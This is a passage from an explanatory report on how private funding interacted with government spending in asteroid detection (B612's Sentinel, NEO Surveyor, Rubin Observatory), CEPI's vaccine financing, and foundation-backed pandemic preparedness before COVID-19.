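NASA's telescope will cost about three and a half times as much as B612 said Sentinel would, which fits Lu's prediction, but Sentinel's estimate might have grown if anyone had built it, as JPL's did. JPL's team had once expected to build NASA's telescope for no more than $450 million, excluding launch and operations. Ball had offered B612 a fixed price, which would have protected it from some of the increase, but if B612 had run short halfway through, it could not have asked Congress for more money.

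GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in July 2026 that NEO Surveyor was still within the cost and schedule set in 2022. But the project had too little money in reserve, and problems with its detectors and a new test chamber had used up spare time. The telescope might also need three observations instead of two to track each object well enough.

NASA has committed to being ready for launch by June 2028 but hopes to launch sooner. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* gives September 2027 as the earliest date. In October 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component, was ready. The shade will keep the telescope cold, and its 864 solar cells will supply about two kilowatts of power (Maglione, 2026, *Completato lo scudo solare del telescopio spaziale NEO Surveyor della NASA*). At the end of 2026 the telescope was still on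 the ground, six years after the deadline in the 2005 law. Its five-year mission aims to find at least two-thirds of the potentially hazardous asteroids of 140 metres or more, so reaching 90% will take longer or need help from other telescopes.

### Whether B612 made asteroids a higher priority

B612 got the attention of Congress and NASA. Lu testified at a U.S. Senate hearing in March 2013 and at a House hearing in April. When members of Congress pressed NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, about asteroids that year, he said of B612 that "they are doing what we need to do".

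But on 15 February 2013, a month before those hearings, an asteroid about 20 metres across had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. The chairman of the House Science Committee talked about the meteor when the committee opened its hearings. Congress would surely have held hearings that spring even if B612 had never existed, although without Sentinel it might not have devoted one to private efforts.

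NASA's spending also began to rise too early for Sentinel to explain it. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the agency's asteroid budget had grown from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million. It had already reached about $20 million in the 2012 budget, which Congress passed in November 2011, seven months before B612 announced Sentinel. B612's founders may have contributed to the increase, since they had been warning about asteroids for years, but so had many astronomers, including some at NASA.

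### Whether a free telescope delayed NASA

Mark Sykes, a planetary scientist on the NEOCam team, argued the opposite in 2015, saying that "the promise of something for free" was keeping NASA from a critical investment. If he was right, B612's promise alone was enough to crowd out public spending, since B612 had almost no money to give. Timothy Swindle of the University of Arizona similarly called Sentinel "just a distraction" if it could not fly.

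NASA's statements give the claim some support. In January 2015 the agency told an advisory panel that it was re-examining its "reliance on the private sector for a space-based NEO survey", according to Scientific American's *Private-Sector Plan to Spot Earth-Threatening Asteroids Struggles to Launch*. This wording implies that NASA had been relying on a private telescope. A 2013 status report on SpaceRef also presented Sentinel as the way around the limits of ground-based telescopes. Officials who were asked why NASA had no such telescope could easily point to Sentinel.

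The dates limit how long the delay could have been. NASA's agreement with B612 lasted a little over three years. NASA had rejected NEOCam before that and rejected it again in 2017, when Sentinel was no longer a serious alternative. NASA also invited no new Discovery proposals between 2010 and late 2014, so NEOCam had no competition to enter for most of those three years.

NASA could have ordered the telescope without a competition in 2012 or 2013, as it did in 2019. But in early 2012 the White House proposed cutting NASA's planetary science budget by about a fifth, which made it a poor time to start a new half-billion-dollar mission. The best evidence for Sykes's view would be a funding request that NASA dropped because of Sentinel, but he cited none in the remarks that *Nature* published. He also had a stake in the question, as a member of the competing team. Sentinel probably made it easier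 for NASA to wait, but NASA would most likely have waited through most of that period anyway.

### Whether NASA would have built it anyway

NEO Surveyor's mandate and design both came before Sentinel. GAO traces the mission's requirement to the 2005 law and describes the project as a continuation of NEOCam, which JPL proposed six years before B612 announced Sentinel. There is no sign that NASA used any design, hardware or data that B612 had paid for. Ball worked on both projects, but it had been building infrared telescopes for NASA long before it worked with B612.

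This makes it hard to call NEO Surveyor a handoff from philanthropy to government. If anything, the idea passed from NASA's studies and a NASA contractor to a foundation that tried to fund it.

NASA had the mandate for fourteen years before it committed to the telescope, so the mandate alone does not explain the timing. For most of that period, NASA said it lacked the money. In 2019, the National Academies gave it a reason to stop judging the telescope as a science mission. The team at JPL had also maintained a workable design through three rejections, mostly with public money. Persistence inside the government seems to have mattered more than anything B612 did, and the Chelyabinsk meteor probably helped too.

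### Two gifts to the Rubin Observatory

Private donors had more success with a telescope on the ground. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, formerly called the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope, will photograph the southern sky every few nights for ten years. Astronomers designed it to study dark matter and distant galaxies as well as asteroids. B612 saw it as a complement to Sentinel, and argued in its *B612 Official Statement to NASA Following Canceled Space Agreement Act* that the two telescopes together would find most of the dangerous asteroids.

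In January 2008 the software developer Charles Simonyi gave the project $20 million through his foundation, and Bill Gates gave $10 million. The telescope's mirrors take years to make, and the money let work on them go ahead long before the government agreed to build the observatory. In 2014 the National Science Foundation approved up to $473 million for construction, and the Department of Energy paid about $168 million for the camera. The observatory released its first images in June 2025.

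That comes to about 21 public dollars for each dollar of the two gifts, but the gifts did not cause all that spending. The National Science Foundation was already paying for design work before 2008, and in 2010 a national panel of astronomers ranked the telescope first among large new ground-based projects. The donors probably saved some time and made the project less risky for the agencies that later paid for it. This claim is better supported than any similar claim for Sentinel.

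Simonyi and Gates paid for a part that the public project would need anyway and never offered to pay for the rest, so their gifts gave the agencies no reason to wait for a free telescope. If Sentinel's supporters had funded NEOCam's detectors, the work might have been useful whichever telescope NASA chose, although $2.8 million would not have paid for much.

A partial gift does not guarantee that someone else will pay for the rest. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen paid for the first stage of a radio telescope in California designed to search for signals from other civilizations. Its designers wanted 350 dishes, but by 2012 it had 42 and its operators were still looking for steady funding. Rubin's donors, by contrast, were supporting a project that federal agencies already wanted.

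### B612's smaller projects

B612 achieved more through its work at the United Nations, which cost far less than a telescope. In 2008, a committee that Schweickart chaired at the Association of Space Explorers, a society of astronauts, called for an international system to deal with asteroid threats. Five years later, the UN General Assembly endorsed plans for two bodies, one to share warnings and one for space agencies to plan how to deflect an asteroid. Both started work in 2014. In January 2025, the warning network issued a notice about asteroid 2024 YR4, which then appeared to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2032. Further observations ruled out that impact. B612's founders deserve only part of the credit for the two bodies, because government scientists and diplomats did much of the work of setting them up.

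Since giving up Sentinel, B612 has concentrated on software. Astronomers usually need at least two images from the same night to tell that a point of light is a moving asteroid. B612 and researchers at the University of Washington developed a program that links single sightings from different nights by testing which orbits would fit them. It can therefore find asteroids in old photographs that astronomers took for other purposes. In 2022 the team announced 104 new asteroids from one public archive, and in 2024 it reported about 27,500 more candidates.

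## Shared funding from the start: CEPI

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a nonprofit association in Oslo, pays companies and research groups to develop vaccines against diseases that could cause epidemics. CEPI had governments among its founders and first donors, whereas B612 tried to build its telescope entirely with private money. Governments promised more than half of the money announced at CEPI's launch.

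### Vaccines that may never have a market

A company can sell a measles vaccine every year, but a vaccine for Nipah virus, which causes occasional outbreaks in Asia, might never sell in quantity. The countries most likely to need a Nipah vaccine may also be unable to pay in advance. *Impact of Vaccines; Health, Economic and Social Perspectives* explains that companies therefore have little incentive to develop such vaccines.

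The investment is also large and risky. *Establishing a Global Vaccine-Development Fund* (Plotkin, Mahmoud and Farrar, 2015) estimates that one new vaccine costs between $500 million and $1 billion or more, including the factory. Only about 7% of projects that reach laboratory and animal testing lead to a licensed vaccine. By 2015, only four large manufacturers still focused on developing vaccines.

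Suppose a vaccine would cost a company $500 million to develop and would earn it $2 billion in a large epidemic, but the chance of such an epidemic before the patent expires is 5%. The expected revenue is 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million, so the company would lose $400 million on average.

The public has much more to gain than the company. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16 killed more than 11,000 people and cost an estimated $53 billion, according to *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*. If the vaccine could avert half of a loss that size, its expected value would be 0.05 × $26.5 billion, or about $1.3 billion, well over twice its cost.

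By 2009, before that epidemic began, scientists had tested at least seven candidate Ebola vaccines in monkeys, with encouraging results. Only one went on to a safety trial in healthy people, and nobody took it further. Plotkin and colleagues blamed what drug developers call the valley of death, the stage between good animal results and the first evidence that a vaccine works in people. Getting through this stage requires making the vaccine to a regulator's standards and running early trials, which most universities and small biotechnology companies can't afford. Once the epidemic was under way, it took a year to start the first field trials.

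### A fund proposed during the epidemic

Jeremy Farrar, one of the article's three authors, directed Wellcome, a large British foundation that pays for medical research. In July 2015, with Ebola still spreading, he and his colleagues called for an international fund that would start with at least $2 billion, half from governments and half from foundations and industry. Scientists and companies would compete for grants, and an independent panel would judge their proposals and renew grants that met their milestones.

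The fund would pay for early human trials and a small stockpile. A drug company, probably with government help, would take on phase 3 trials, the large and expensive studies that test whether a vaccine prevents disease. Plotkin and colleagues argued that if such a fund had taken one Ebola vaccine through early trials before 2014, health workers could have started vaccinating people at the beginning of the epidemic. That is plausible, but only if the fund had picked Ebola from the dozens of infections that had no good vaccine.

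Others had been discussing the idea too. It gained momentum in October 2015 at a meeting the WHO hosted in Oslo, according to *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships*, a study of CEPI's agreements. CEPI's founders settled the early plans the following January at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. The founders were the governments of Norway and India, the Gates Foundation, Wellcome and the Forum.

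Public officials ran CEPI while it was getting started. Norway's government provided the interim secretariat, and John-Arne Røttingen of the Norwegian Institute of Public Health became interim chief executive in June 2016 (CEPI, 2016). The head of India's biotechnology department chaired the interim board.

### Who paid at the launch

On 18 January 2017 CEPI announced $460 million in commitments, almost half of the $1 billion it wanted for its first five years (CEPI, 2017). To have vaccines ready for use if an outbreak began, it planned to develop two promising candidates each for Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS, a coronavirus disease that scientists had first identified in 2012.

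Gates and Wellcome each promised $100 million over five years. Japan promised $125 million and Norway about $120 million over the same period, while Germany promised about $10.6 million for 2017 alone. Governments thus promised $255.6 million of the $455.6 million total, or 56%. Their share was likely to rise, because India had not yet settled the size of its contribution and Germany planned to give more.

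CEPI's table of contributions, dated 29 April 2026, separates its core funding, which pays for its five-year plans, from its other income. Subtracting the core funding from the total leaves $1,432 million, most of which donors gave for COVID-19.

| Money | Total | From private and philanthropic sources | Private share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch pledges, January 2017 | $456 million | $200 million | 44% |
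| Core money, 2017–21 | $789 million | $188 million | 24% |
| Core money, 2022–26 | $2,107 million | $349 million | 17% |
| Other money, largely for COVID-19 | $1,432 million | $49 million | 3% |
| All contributions (excluding the launch pledges as a separate item) | $4,328 million | $586 million | 14% |

Private donors' contributions to core funding rose by 86% from the first period to the second, but their share fell because government contributions nearly tripled, from $601 million to $1,758 million. Neither group seems to have cut back because the other was paying.

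In the second period governments gave about $5 for every private dollar, but that ratio is weak evidence that private funding led to public funding, because both arrived together in 2017. If Gates and Wellcome left now, CEPI would lose roughly a sixth of its core income, which would hurt but leave most of its work intact. In that sense, governments have largely taken over CEPI, though they had less to take over than at the crop research centres.

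### How COVID-19 changes the shares

Private donors supplied 19% of CEPI's funds, excluding the COVID-19 money. Their share falls to 14% when that money is included, because almost all of it came from governments. The United States, for example, first gave to CEPI in 2020.

The 3% private share of this money probably understates what the foundations contributed to CEPI's work on COVID-19. Governments could give money to CEPI in early 2020 because it already had staff, scientific advisers and contracts with vaccine developers. The foundations had paid for about a quarter of its core budget. CEPI backed 14 COVID-19 vaccines, including early versions of those from Moderna and AstraZeneca. It also provided most of the funding for Novavax's vaccine, according to Wellcome.

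Governments would have paid for COVID-19 vaccines without CEPI, and the richest ones spent far more on them directly. CEPI's money mattered more for vaccines that were also meant for poor countries.

### What the foundations supplied besides cash

Farrar helped write the public case for the fund while running Wellcome, which could pay for part of it. Wellcome and Gates staff also worked closely with the Norwegian secretariat. Wellcome made a separate grant for the secretariat's running costs, listed in 360Giving's public database of British grants as *Supporting various operational activities of the CEPI secretariat*. Few donors want to pay for an office, but CEPI needed one to call for vaccine proposals.

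The foundations could also commit early and for longer than some governments. At the launch, both foundations promised money for five years, while Germany's firm commitment covered one. In January 2022, seven weeks before CEPI's next fundraising conference, they each pledged $150 million and called on governments to meet CEPI's target. The United Kingdom and Japan then pledged before the conference opened. The foundations' example may have helped, but Britain was hosting the event and Japan had supported CEPI from the start, so both countries would probably have given anyway.

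The influence of the foundations' reputations is harder to judge. Bill Gates could get ministers' attention, and the involvement of two experienced funders of medical research may have reassured governments that someone had examined the science. But Norway and India had committed before the launch, and four independent reviews of the Ebola epidemic had called for a new system for developing vaccines against epidemic diseases. Governments might well have set up a similar fund without the foundations, though probably later.

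### Access and control

Before its launch, CEPI (2016) adopted three operating principles: equitable access, cost coverage, and shared risks and benefits. These can conflict, because a company may accept a grant that covers its costs and still want to charge high prices or serve rich customers first in an emergency.

In 2022, Jaume Vidal of Health Action International, which campaigns for access to medicines, told the foreign aid news site Devex that civil society groups still believed in CEPI's mission. But he said they worried about the secrecy of its deals and who would be able to get the vaccines. He also said CEPI lacked many of the community voices found in the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, where patients' groups help to raise money and awareness.

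CEPI's answer on access is mainly its contracts, which give it certain rights over how a company behaves. It can also point to Novavax, which by January 2022 had made more than 1 billion doses available to COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines that CEPI helped lead. These are reasonable replies, but outsiders can't judge contract terms they can't read, and doses made available may arrive late or not at all. Wellcome's own announcement that month cited an estimate that equal access to vaccines in poorer countries would have averted 70% of COVID-19 deaths. CEPI had helped develop vaccines, but it did not control who bought the first doses.

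Donors have seats on CEPI's board. When CEPI named its first permanent board, it set aside four seats for investors and expected three to go to governments and one to a foundation. That would give foundations a quarter of the investors' seats, close to their 24% share of core funding at the time. The board also included the head of the vaccine business at Takeda, a Japanese drug company that had backed CEPI's launch. CEPI needs people who know how to make vaccines, but a company that might receive its grants has an interest in how strict the access terms are.

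The main donors also sit on an Investors Council, which elects their representatives to the board, according to CEPI's *Invest in innovation*. This gives donor governments more formal control over CEPI than they would have over a foundation's own vaccine programme. It gives less control to people in countries where Lassa fever or Nipah spreads, unless their governments are also donors.

### The 2022 replenishment

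CEPI raised money steadily but never reached its targets for core funding. A year after its launch, it had $625 million of its $1 billion target, with new commitments from Belgium, Australia and Canada, according to Devex's *CEPI, a year in*. Its core funding for 2017–21 came to $789 million.

CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for 2022–26. Its fundraising conference, in London in March 2022, took place while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, which should have made it an unusually good time to ask. *CEPI hopeful despite underwhelming replenishment* (Ravelo, 2022) reported that CEPI raised just over $1.5 billion. That total included $236 million left over from its COVID-19 work, so new pledges came to about $1.3 billion, of which Gates and Wellcome supplied 23%. Canada and Saudi Arabia, which had previously given $88.8 million and $150 million, pledged nothing at the conference.

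Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, said several donors had not been ready to announce their pledges and that more money would follow. More money did follow, mostly from governments, but core funding for the period had reached only $2.1 billion, or 60% of the target, by April 2026.

Hatchett also thought it was harder to get donors to pay for research than for medicines or existing vaccines, because with those products "the donor knows exactly what they are purchasing". A government that buys 10 million doses of measles vaccine can count the children it protects, but it may never have anything comparable to show voters if it helps pay for a Nipah vaccine.

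### American money after USAID

The United States has given CEPI $217 million in total, according to *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025, updated August 2026), a status report by the American health research organization KFF. That is about 5% of everything CEPI has raised, but the country had become a more important funder than this share suggests. It provided $100 million for fiscal 2024 alone, almost a quarter of CEPI's average annual core income in 2022–26.

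USAID managed this support until the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025. The administration's initial freeze on foreign aid did not cover CEPI, but a later list of cancelled USAID awards included CEPI's contract. CEPI told KFF that it had never received a termination notice. The administration has not given CEPI any regular funding, although CEPI was not among the 66 international organizations that the United States withdrew from in January 2026.

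Congress has continued to appropriate money for CEPI and has told officials to keep the amount in line with earlier years, even though the administration asked for none. The executive branch has to pay out the money, and as of August 2026, CEPI had not received it. To replace $100 million a year, Gates and Wellcome would have to give well over twice what they pledged in 2022.

CEPI has appealed to American interests by saying that it has spent far more on vaccine developers in the United States than it has received from the US government. That may persuade members of Congress, but it has not yet persuaded the officials who control the payments.

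The administration did pledge $50 million to a separate CEPI appeal for vaccines and treatments against an Ebola outbreak. So it was willing to pay CEPI in an emergency but not for preparation. Healy and Malhotra found a similar pattern among the voters they studied, who rewarded disaster relief but not prevention.

### Raising money during an Ebola outbreak

The 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo involved Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic. By 13 September, the outbreak had caused more than 7,200 confirmed cases and more than 3,500 deaths, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026). There was no licensed vaccine against Bundibugyo virus. At its launch, CEPI had said it would look into supporting vaccines against several strains of Ebola.

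CEPI is backing five candidate vaccines for Bundibugyo virus and says its earlier investments in adaptable vaccine technology made a fast response possible. But nine years after its launch, doctors again faced an Ebola epidemic without a licensed vaccine, which is what its founders had wanted to prevent. CEPI could not prepare for every virus, particularly with less money than it had asked for.

CEPI's record on other diseases is mixed. It contributed to the first licensed vaccine for chikungunya, a painful mosquito-borne disease. Vaccines for its original targets, Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS, were in clinical trials in August 2026. Progress has been slow compared with that on COVID-19 vaccines, but CEPI originally aimed to have candidates ready for an outbreak, not to get them licensed.

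CEPI's plan for 2027–31 would cost $3.6 billion. It would spend 60% of its programme money on vaccines and research into families of viruses, 15% on technologies that developers can quickly adapt to a new virus, 15% on networks of laboratories, manufacturers and regulators, and the rest on other work, including AI and biosecurity. The goal is to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. CEPI's deputy chief executive has said full funding would let CEPI cover more than three-quarters of the threats that may emerge. This estimate is hard to check because nobody knows which virus will come next.

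CEPI had secured $1.1 billion by February 2026, when it asked donors for the remaining $2.5 billion. Much of the secured money was not new. It consisted of early German pledges and funds carried over from foundations and other donors for existing vaccine programmes (Ravelo, 2026, *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*).

In May, the European Union committed €73.7 million for 2026 and 2027, keeping its annual funding at the same level, and Singapore pledged $12 million for 2027–30 (CEPI, 2026). In September, while the Ebola outbreak was still spreading, Norway pledged $106 million, Britain up to $134 million and Ethiopia an unstated amount (CEPI, 2026).

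Some of the most loyal donors gave no more than before. Norway pledged 1 billion kroner, the same sum it had offered in 2017, though nine years of inflation had reduced its value. Britain pledged up to £100 million, more than a third less than the £160 million it had promised in 2022.

The May and September pledges total less than $350 million, under a seventh of the $2.5 billion. Other donors may still contribute, since more than half a billion dollars arrived after the 2022 conference, and the US administration could release money that Congress has already approved. But there was apparently no closing total by early December 2026, less than a month before the new plan was due to begin.

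## Foundation work on pandemics before COVID-19 and what governments adopted

Foundations began paying for work on pandemics and biological weapons almost two decades before COVID-19 appeared. Most of this money bought advice, training and exercises, which cost far less than CEPI's vaccines. Governments could benefit just by acting on the advice, without taking over a large bill, but they often didn't act on it until the pandemic had started.

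### Sloan and the anthrax letters

The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, which mostly supports science, spent $44.1 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010. US biodefence funding grew by more than 2,000% over the same decade. In autumn 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and that explains the growth much better than Sloan's programme does. The foundation credits its programme with drawing the attention to biological threats that led to the growth. But Paula Olsiewski, a programme director at Sloan, said in GiveWell's *A conversation with Paula Olsiewski on July 19, 2013* (2013) that an attack leads people to demand action, and that the pressure disappears after a few quiet years.

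Some individual projects are easier to trace. Sloan funded the development of Ready.gov, the Department of Homeland Security's website on preparing for emergencies, and the government received it as a finished product. Sloan also sponsored a National Academies committee, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, that proposed a national board to advise on dangerous biological research. The government set up the board in 2004, but it had limited influence. It first opposed publishing experiments that adapted a bird flu virus to ferrets, but the work later appeared.

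Sloan also worked on the risks of selling synthetic DNA. Companies make DNA to order, and the genetic sequences of viruses such as smallpox are public, so a customer might be able to buy parts of one by post. Sloan funded a study of the problem, published in 2007. In 2010 the US government issued voluntary guidance asking companies to check both the customer and the sequence before filling an order. Olsiewski thought Sloan's work was partly responsible for the guidance. In 2024, after many other groups had also worked on the problem, the White House said that from 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen orders.

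Carnegie had less success with the international treaty banning biological weapons, which had no system of verification. In 2000 it approved grants for strengthening the treaty. The talks made so little progress that the foundation had to look for another approach, according to Carnegie Corporation (2009). The United States rejected the draft verification agreement in 2001.

Sloan usually funds a subject for about ten years, so it left on schedule. By 2013 Carnegie and MacArthur had left the field too.

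### Disease networks in the Mekong

In February 1999 the Rockefeller Foundation brought together health officials from Cambodia, China, Laos, Myanmar, Thailand and Vietnam. The officials worried that a new disease could cross a border before anyone noticed it, and they agreed to form the Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance network (MBDS). The network was deliberately informal so that officials who trusted one another could share news of an outbreak without going through their ministries. In a case study, the Rockefeller Foundation describes joint investigations of dengue in 2005, typhoid and malaria in 2006, and avian flu in 2007.

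Other private funders joined later. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) co-sponsored the network's first pandemic flu exercise in 2007, according to NTI's *Mekong Basin Disease Surveillance Network*. Rockefeller, NTI and the Skoll Global Threats Fund then helped create CORDS, an organization that links MBDS with similar networks in Africa, Europe and the Middle East. CORDS's *The First Fifteen Months* (2014) lists grants of $1 million each from Skoll and Rockefeller and $1.5 million from Gates.

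Public donors gave much larger sums. Most of the figures below are from Rosalia Sciortino (2021, in *COVID-19*), who ran Rockefeller's Bangkok office in the early 2000s.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller, cross-border health | 2001–07 | About $2 million a year |
| Rockefeller, networks in Asia and Africa | 2007–12 | $22 million |
| Asian Development Bank, four Mekong countries | 2005–15 | $89.75 million |
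| Australia, Asia-Pacific region | 2006–15 | A$194 million |
| USAID, Emerging Pandemic Threats programme | From 2009 | $400 million |

*Key Findings and Lessons from an Evaluation* (MacPherson, Kimball and colleagues, 2013) claims that the American programme built directly on the work of Rockefeller's grantees and that the Asian Development Bank modelled its Mekong projects on it. Some of the authors worked for Rockefeller. Sciortino, who also admires the networks, says that SARS in 2002–03 and the avian flu that followed triggered the public spending. The epidemics probably explain most of the money, while the networks influenced how donors spent some of it.

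Rockefeller ended its support for MBDS in 2012. Its evaluators found that it had not planned its exit early enough, which is surprising because the foundation's health division had once written its withdrawal into its contracts. Rockefeller did give MBDS a final grant to become a legal body that could raise its own money. This seems to have worked, since the network continued with help from governments outside the region. According to MBDS (2021), officials from Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam took part in an exercise on vaccination and border controls in May 2021. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which also carries out Nunn-Lugar projects, paid for the exercise, and Canada paid for a shared system for reporting outbreaks.

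Government interest in coronaviruses had also faded by then. The main US funder of infectious disease research spent $104.7 million on coronaviruses in 2004, $14.9 million in 2010 and $27.7 million in 2019. SARS had not come back, and officials moved the money to influenza.

Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia reported very few COVID-19 deaths in 2020. Twenty years of practice may have helped, but these countries also restricted travel early, and the two effects are hard to separate.

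### A think tank with too much government money

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, founded in 1998, depended on Sloan in its early years and later relied on government grants and contracts. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, saw this reliance on government money as a problem. Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* (2017) explains that the contracts took up senior staff's time and limited the Center's independence. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy gave the Center $16 million over three years.

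The grant was worth about $5.3 million a year, but Open Philanthropy expected it to raise the Center's annual budget by only $2.7 million, to $8 million. The rest was meant to replace other income, some of it public. About $1.5 million a year would let staff turn down projects they considered less important, and $1.3 million would partly replace support from the medical centre that had previously housed them.

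Open Philanthropy had given the Center $2.7 million for its fellowship programme in 2016, and added $20.2 million in September 2019. This brought the three grants to $39 million, nearly as much as Sloan had spent on its whole programme. But Open Philanthropy admitted that it saw less evidence of the Center's influence on policy in recent years than in the period after the anthrax attacks. Some of the Center's influence may have come through people such as its director, Tom Inglesby, who later advised the Biden administration on COVID-19.

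Open Philanthropy also supported a bipartisan commission on biodefence led by former senator Joe Lieberman and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. The commission began work in 2014 and published 33 recommendations the next year. It called for a national biodefence strategy, with the vice president in charge. Congress required a strategy in 2016, and the White House published one in 2018 but put the health secretary in charge. In February 2020, Congress's auditor found that agencies still had no clear process for making decisions together. That month, with COVID-19 spreading, President Trump put the vice president in charge of the response.

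In January 2021 the commission called for an "Apollo Program" for biodefence that would cost about $10 billion a year. That September the White House proposed a $65 billion pandemic plan, which it also compared to the Apollo programme. Congress did not provide close to that amount.

### Clade X and Event 201

The Center was already using role-playing exercises to get officials' attention before it received grants from Open Philanthropy. In its 2005 exercise, Atlantic Storm, former senior officials played heads of state responding to a smallpox attack. Open Philanthropy funded a later exercise, Clade X, held in Washington in May 2018. Former officials and a serving member of Congress played the president's advisers in a scenario where an engineered virus killed 150 million people worldwide. The Center concluded that the United States needed to be able to produce vaccines against new diseases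 in months instead of years.

That same month, however, the White House broke up the National Security Council's directorate for global health security. Its first head, Beth Cameron, had already moved to NTI, and she returned to run the directorate when President Biden restored it in 2021. The government, which had trained her, then benefited from her time at a private organization.

In October 2019 the Center held Event 201 in New York with the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum. This time the imaginary disease was a coronavirus that spread from pigs to people and killed 65 million. The organizers recommended that governments keep travel and trade going in a severe pandemic. Within months most governments had restricted travel. They may have been right to ignore the advice on travel, since Australia and New Zealand closed their borders and did better than most countries.

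Officials also had plenty of warnings. In 2019, the US health department ran its own exercise with twelve states, simulating a flu pandemic that began in China. The exercise exposed confusion over who was in charge. If the government's own exercise didn't lead officials to resolve that confusion in time, a private one was unlikely to do so.

The clearest later parallel is the 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries took up in June 2021. It extends CEPI's 100-day goal for vaccines to tests and treatments. This is close to what the Center wanted after Clade X, but CEPI and British government advisers developed the plan, and the fast development of COVID-19 vaccines had shown that the goal might be achievable.

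### The Global Health Security Index

NTI received $476,859 from Open Philanthropy in 2017 to plan an index of countries' readiness for epidemics, with a further grant from the Robertson Foundation. Open Philanthropy then gave $3.56 million to build it with the Johns Hopkins Center and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The first edition came out in October 2019 and covered 195 countries, whose average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5, and the United Kingdom was second.

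Both countries then did badly. *Explaining covid-19 performance* (Baum, 2021) compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 19 October 2020. The correlation was 0.35, so countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths. Ten extra points on the Index was associated with about 56 more deaths per million. Vietnam had few deaths despite scoring only 49.1. Baum and her co-authors thought the Index had left out important factors such as political leadership, inequality, sick pay and whether a country is an island. They accepted that it had been right that the world as a whole was not ready.

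The GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* replied that the scores measured national capacities described in public documents, not how well individual American states carried out testing. That is a fair description, but it is also an admission that a country can score well and still fail in practice.

The makers' stronger reply came in 2023. Richer countries tend to have older populations, and they also count more of their dead. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, several of whom worked on the Index, corrected for both. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and calculated a ratio for each of 183 countries:

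mortality ratio = actual excess deaths ÷ deaths expected at US COVID-19 death rates for each age group.

The age-adjusted ratio divides a country's excess deaths by the deaths its population would have suffered at American rates. A country with 5,000 excess deaths, where American rates would have produced 10,000, has a ratio of 0.5. Before the adjustment for age, the correlation between Index scores and excess deaths was 0.11, which was not statistically significant. After the adjustment it was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths for their age structure. Allowing for income, a score ten points higher was associated with a ratio about 0.42 lower. The world average ratio was 1.79.

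The correction is reasonable, but the result did not hold when the researchers used excess death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*. They said those estimates depended more on reported deaths. The parts of the Index that fitted best also had little to do with pandemic planning.

| Measure | Correlation with mortality ratio |
|---|---|
| Whole Index | −0.39 |
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
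| Capacity of clinics and hospitals | −0.41 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 (not significant) |

The Index may therefore have measured good government more than preparation for epidemics. The weak result for exercises is awkward for the funders of Clade X and Event 201, but the indicator covers countries' own exercises and cannot show whether a particular exercise was useful.

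NTI's *The Global Health Security Index* lists several public uses of its scores. Siouxsie Wiles, a scientist who advised New Zealand's government, told a newspaper that the Index "really saved us" by showing officials how unprepared the country was. New Zealand had scored 54, compared with 83.5 for the United States. The World Bank has used part of the Index to help decide which countries' health preparations to support.

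NTI also claims some credit for the Pandemic Fund, which governments and foundations set up at the World Bank in 2022 to help poorer countries prepare. The Index's 2019 report had recommended new international funding. But a G20 panel made a similar proposal in 2021, after COVID-19 had killed millions of people and given finance ministers much more reason to listen. According to the GHS Index website, the Index's data supported the panel's recommendations. NTI hoped the fund would use the Index to measure progress, but the fund relies mainly on assessments by the WHO and governments.

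### The Seattle Flu Study

In 2018, researchers in the Seattle Flu Study began collecting nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers to learn how respiratory viruses spread through a city. Bill Gates's private office put about $20 million into the project, which was still running when COVID-19 arrived.

In early 2020 Helen Chu, who led the study, asked state and federal officials for permission to test its swabs for the new coronavirus. They refused because the laboratory was not certified to diagnose patients and the volunteers had not agreed to that use. In late February the team tested the swabs anyway and found the virus in a teenager who had not travelled abroad. The case was one of the first signs that the virus was spreading within the United States. Officials soon told the researchers to stop testing.

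They resumed in March in a new project, run with the local health department, that let people take swabs at home. In May the Food and Drug Administration made them pause again until they had further approval. Private donors had paid for a working surveillance system, but nobody had arranged in advance for the government to use its results. A few meetings with regulators in 2018 might have been more useful than collecting some of the swabs.

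### mRNA vaccines, where the state came first

The Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. The US government funded mRNA companies before foundations did. DARPA, the Pentagon agency for high-risk research, awarded Moderna up to $25 million in October 2013 to develop mRNA medicines against new diseases and biological weapons. The Gates Foundation's first grant to the company, $20 million for work on HIV, came in January 2016. CureVac, a German mRNA company, also received DARPA money first, in 2011, followed by a Gates investment in 2015.

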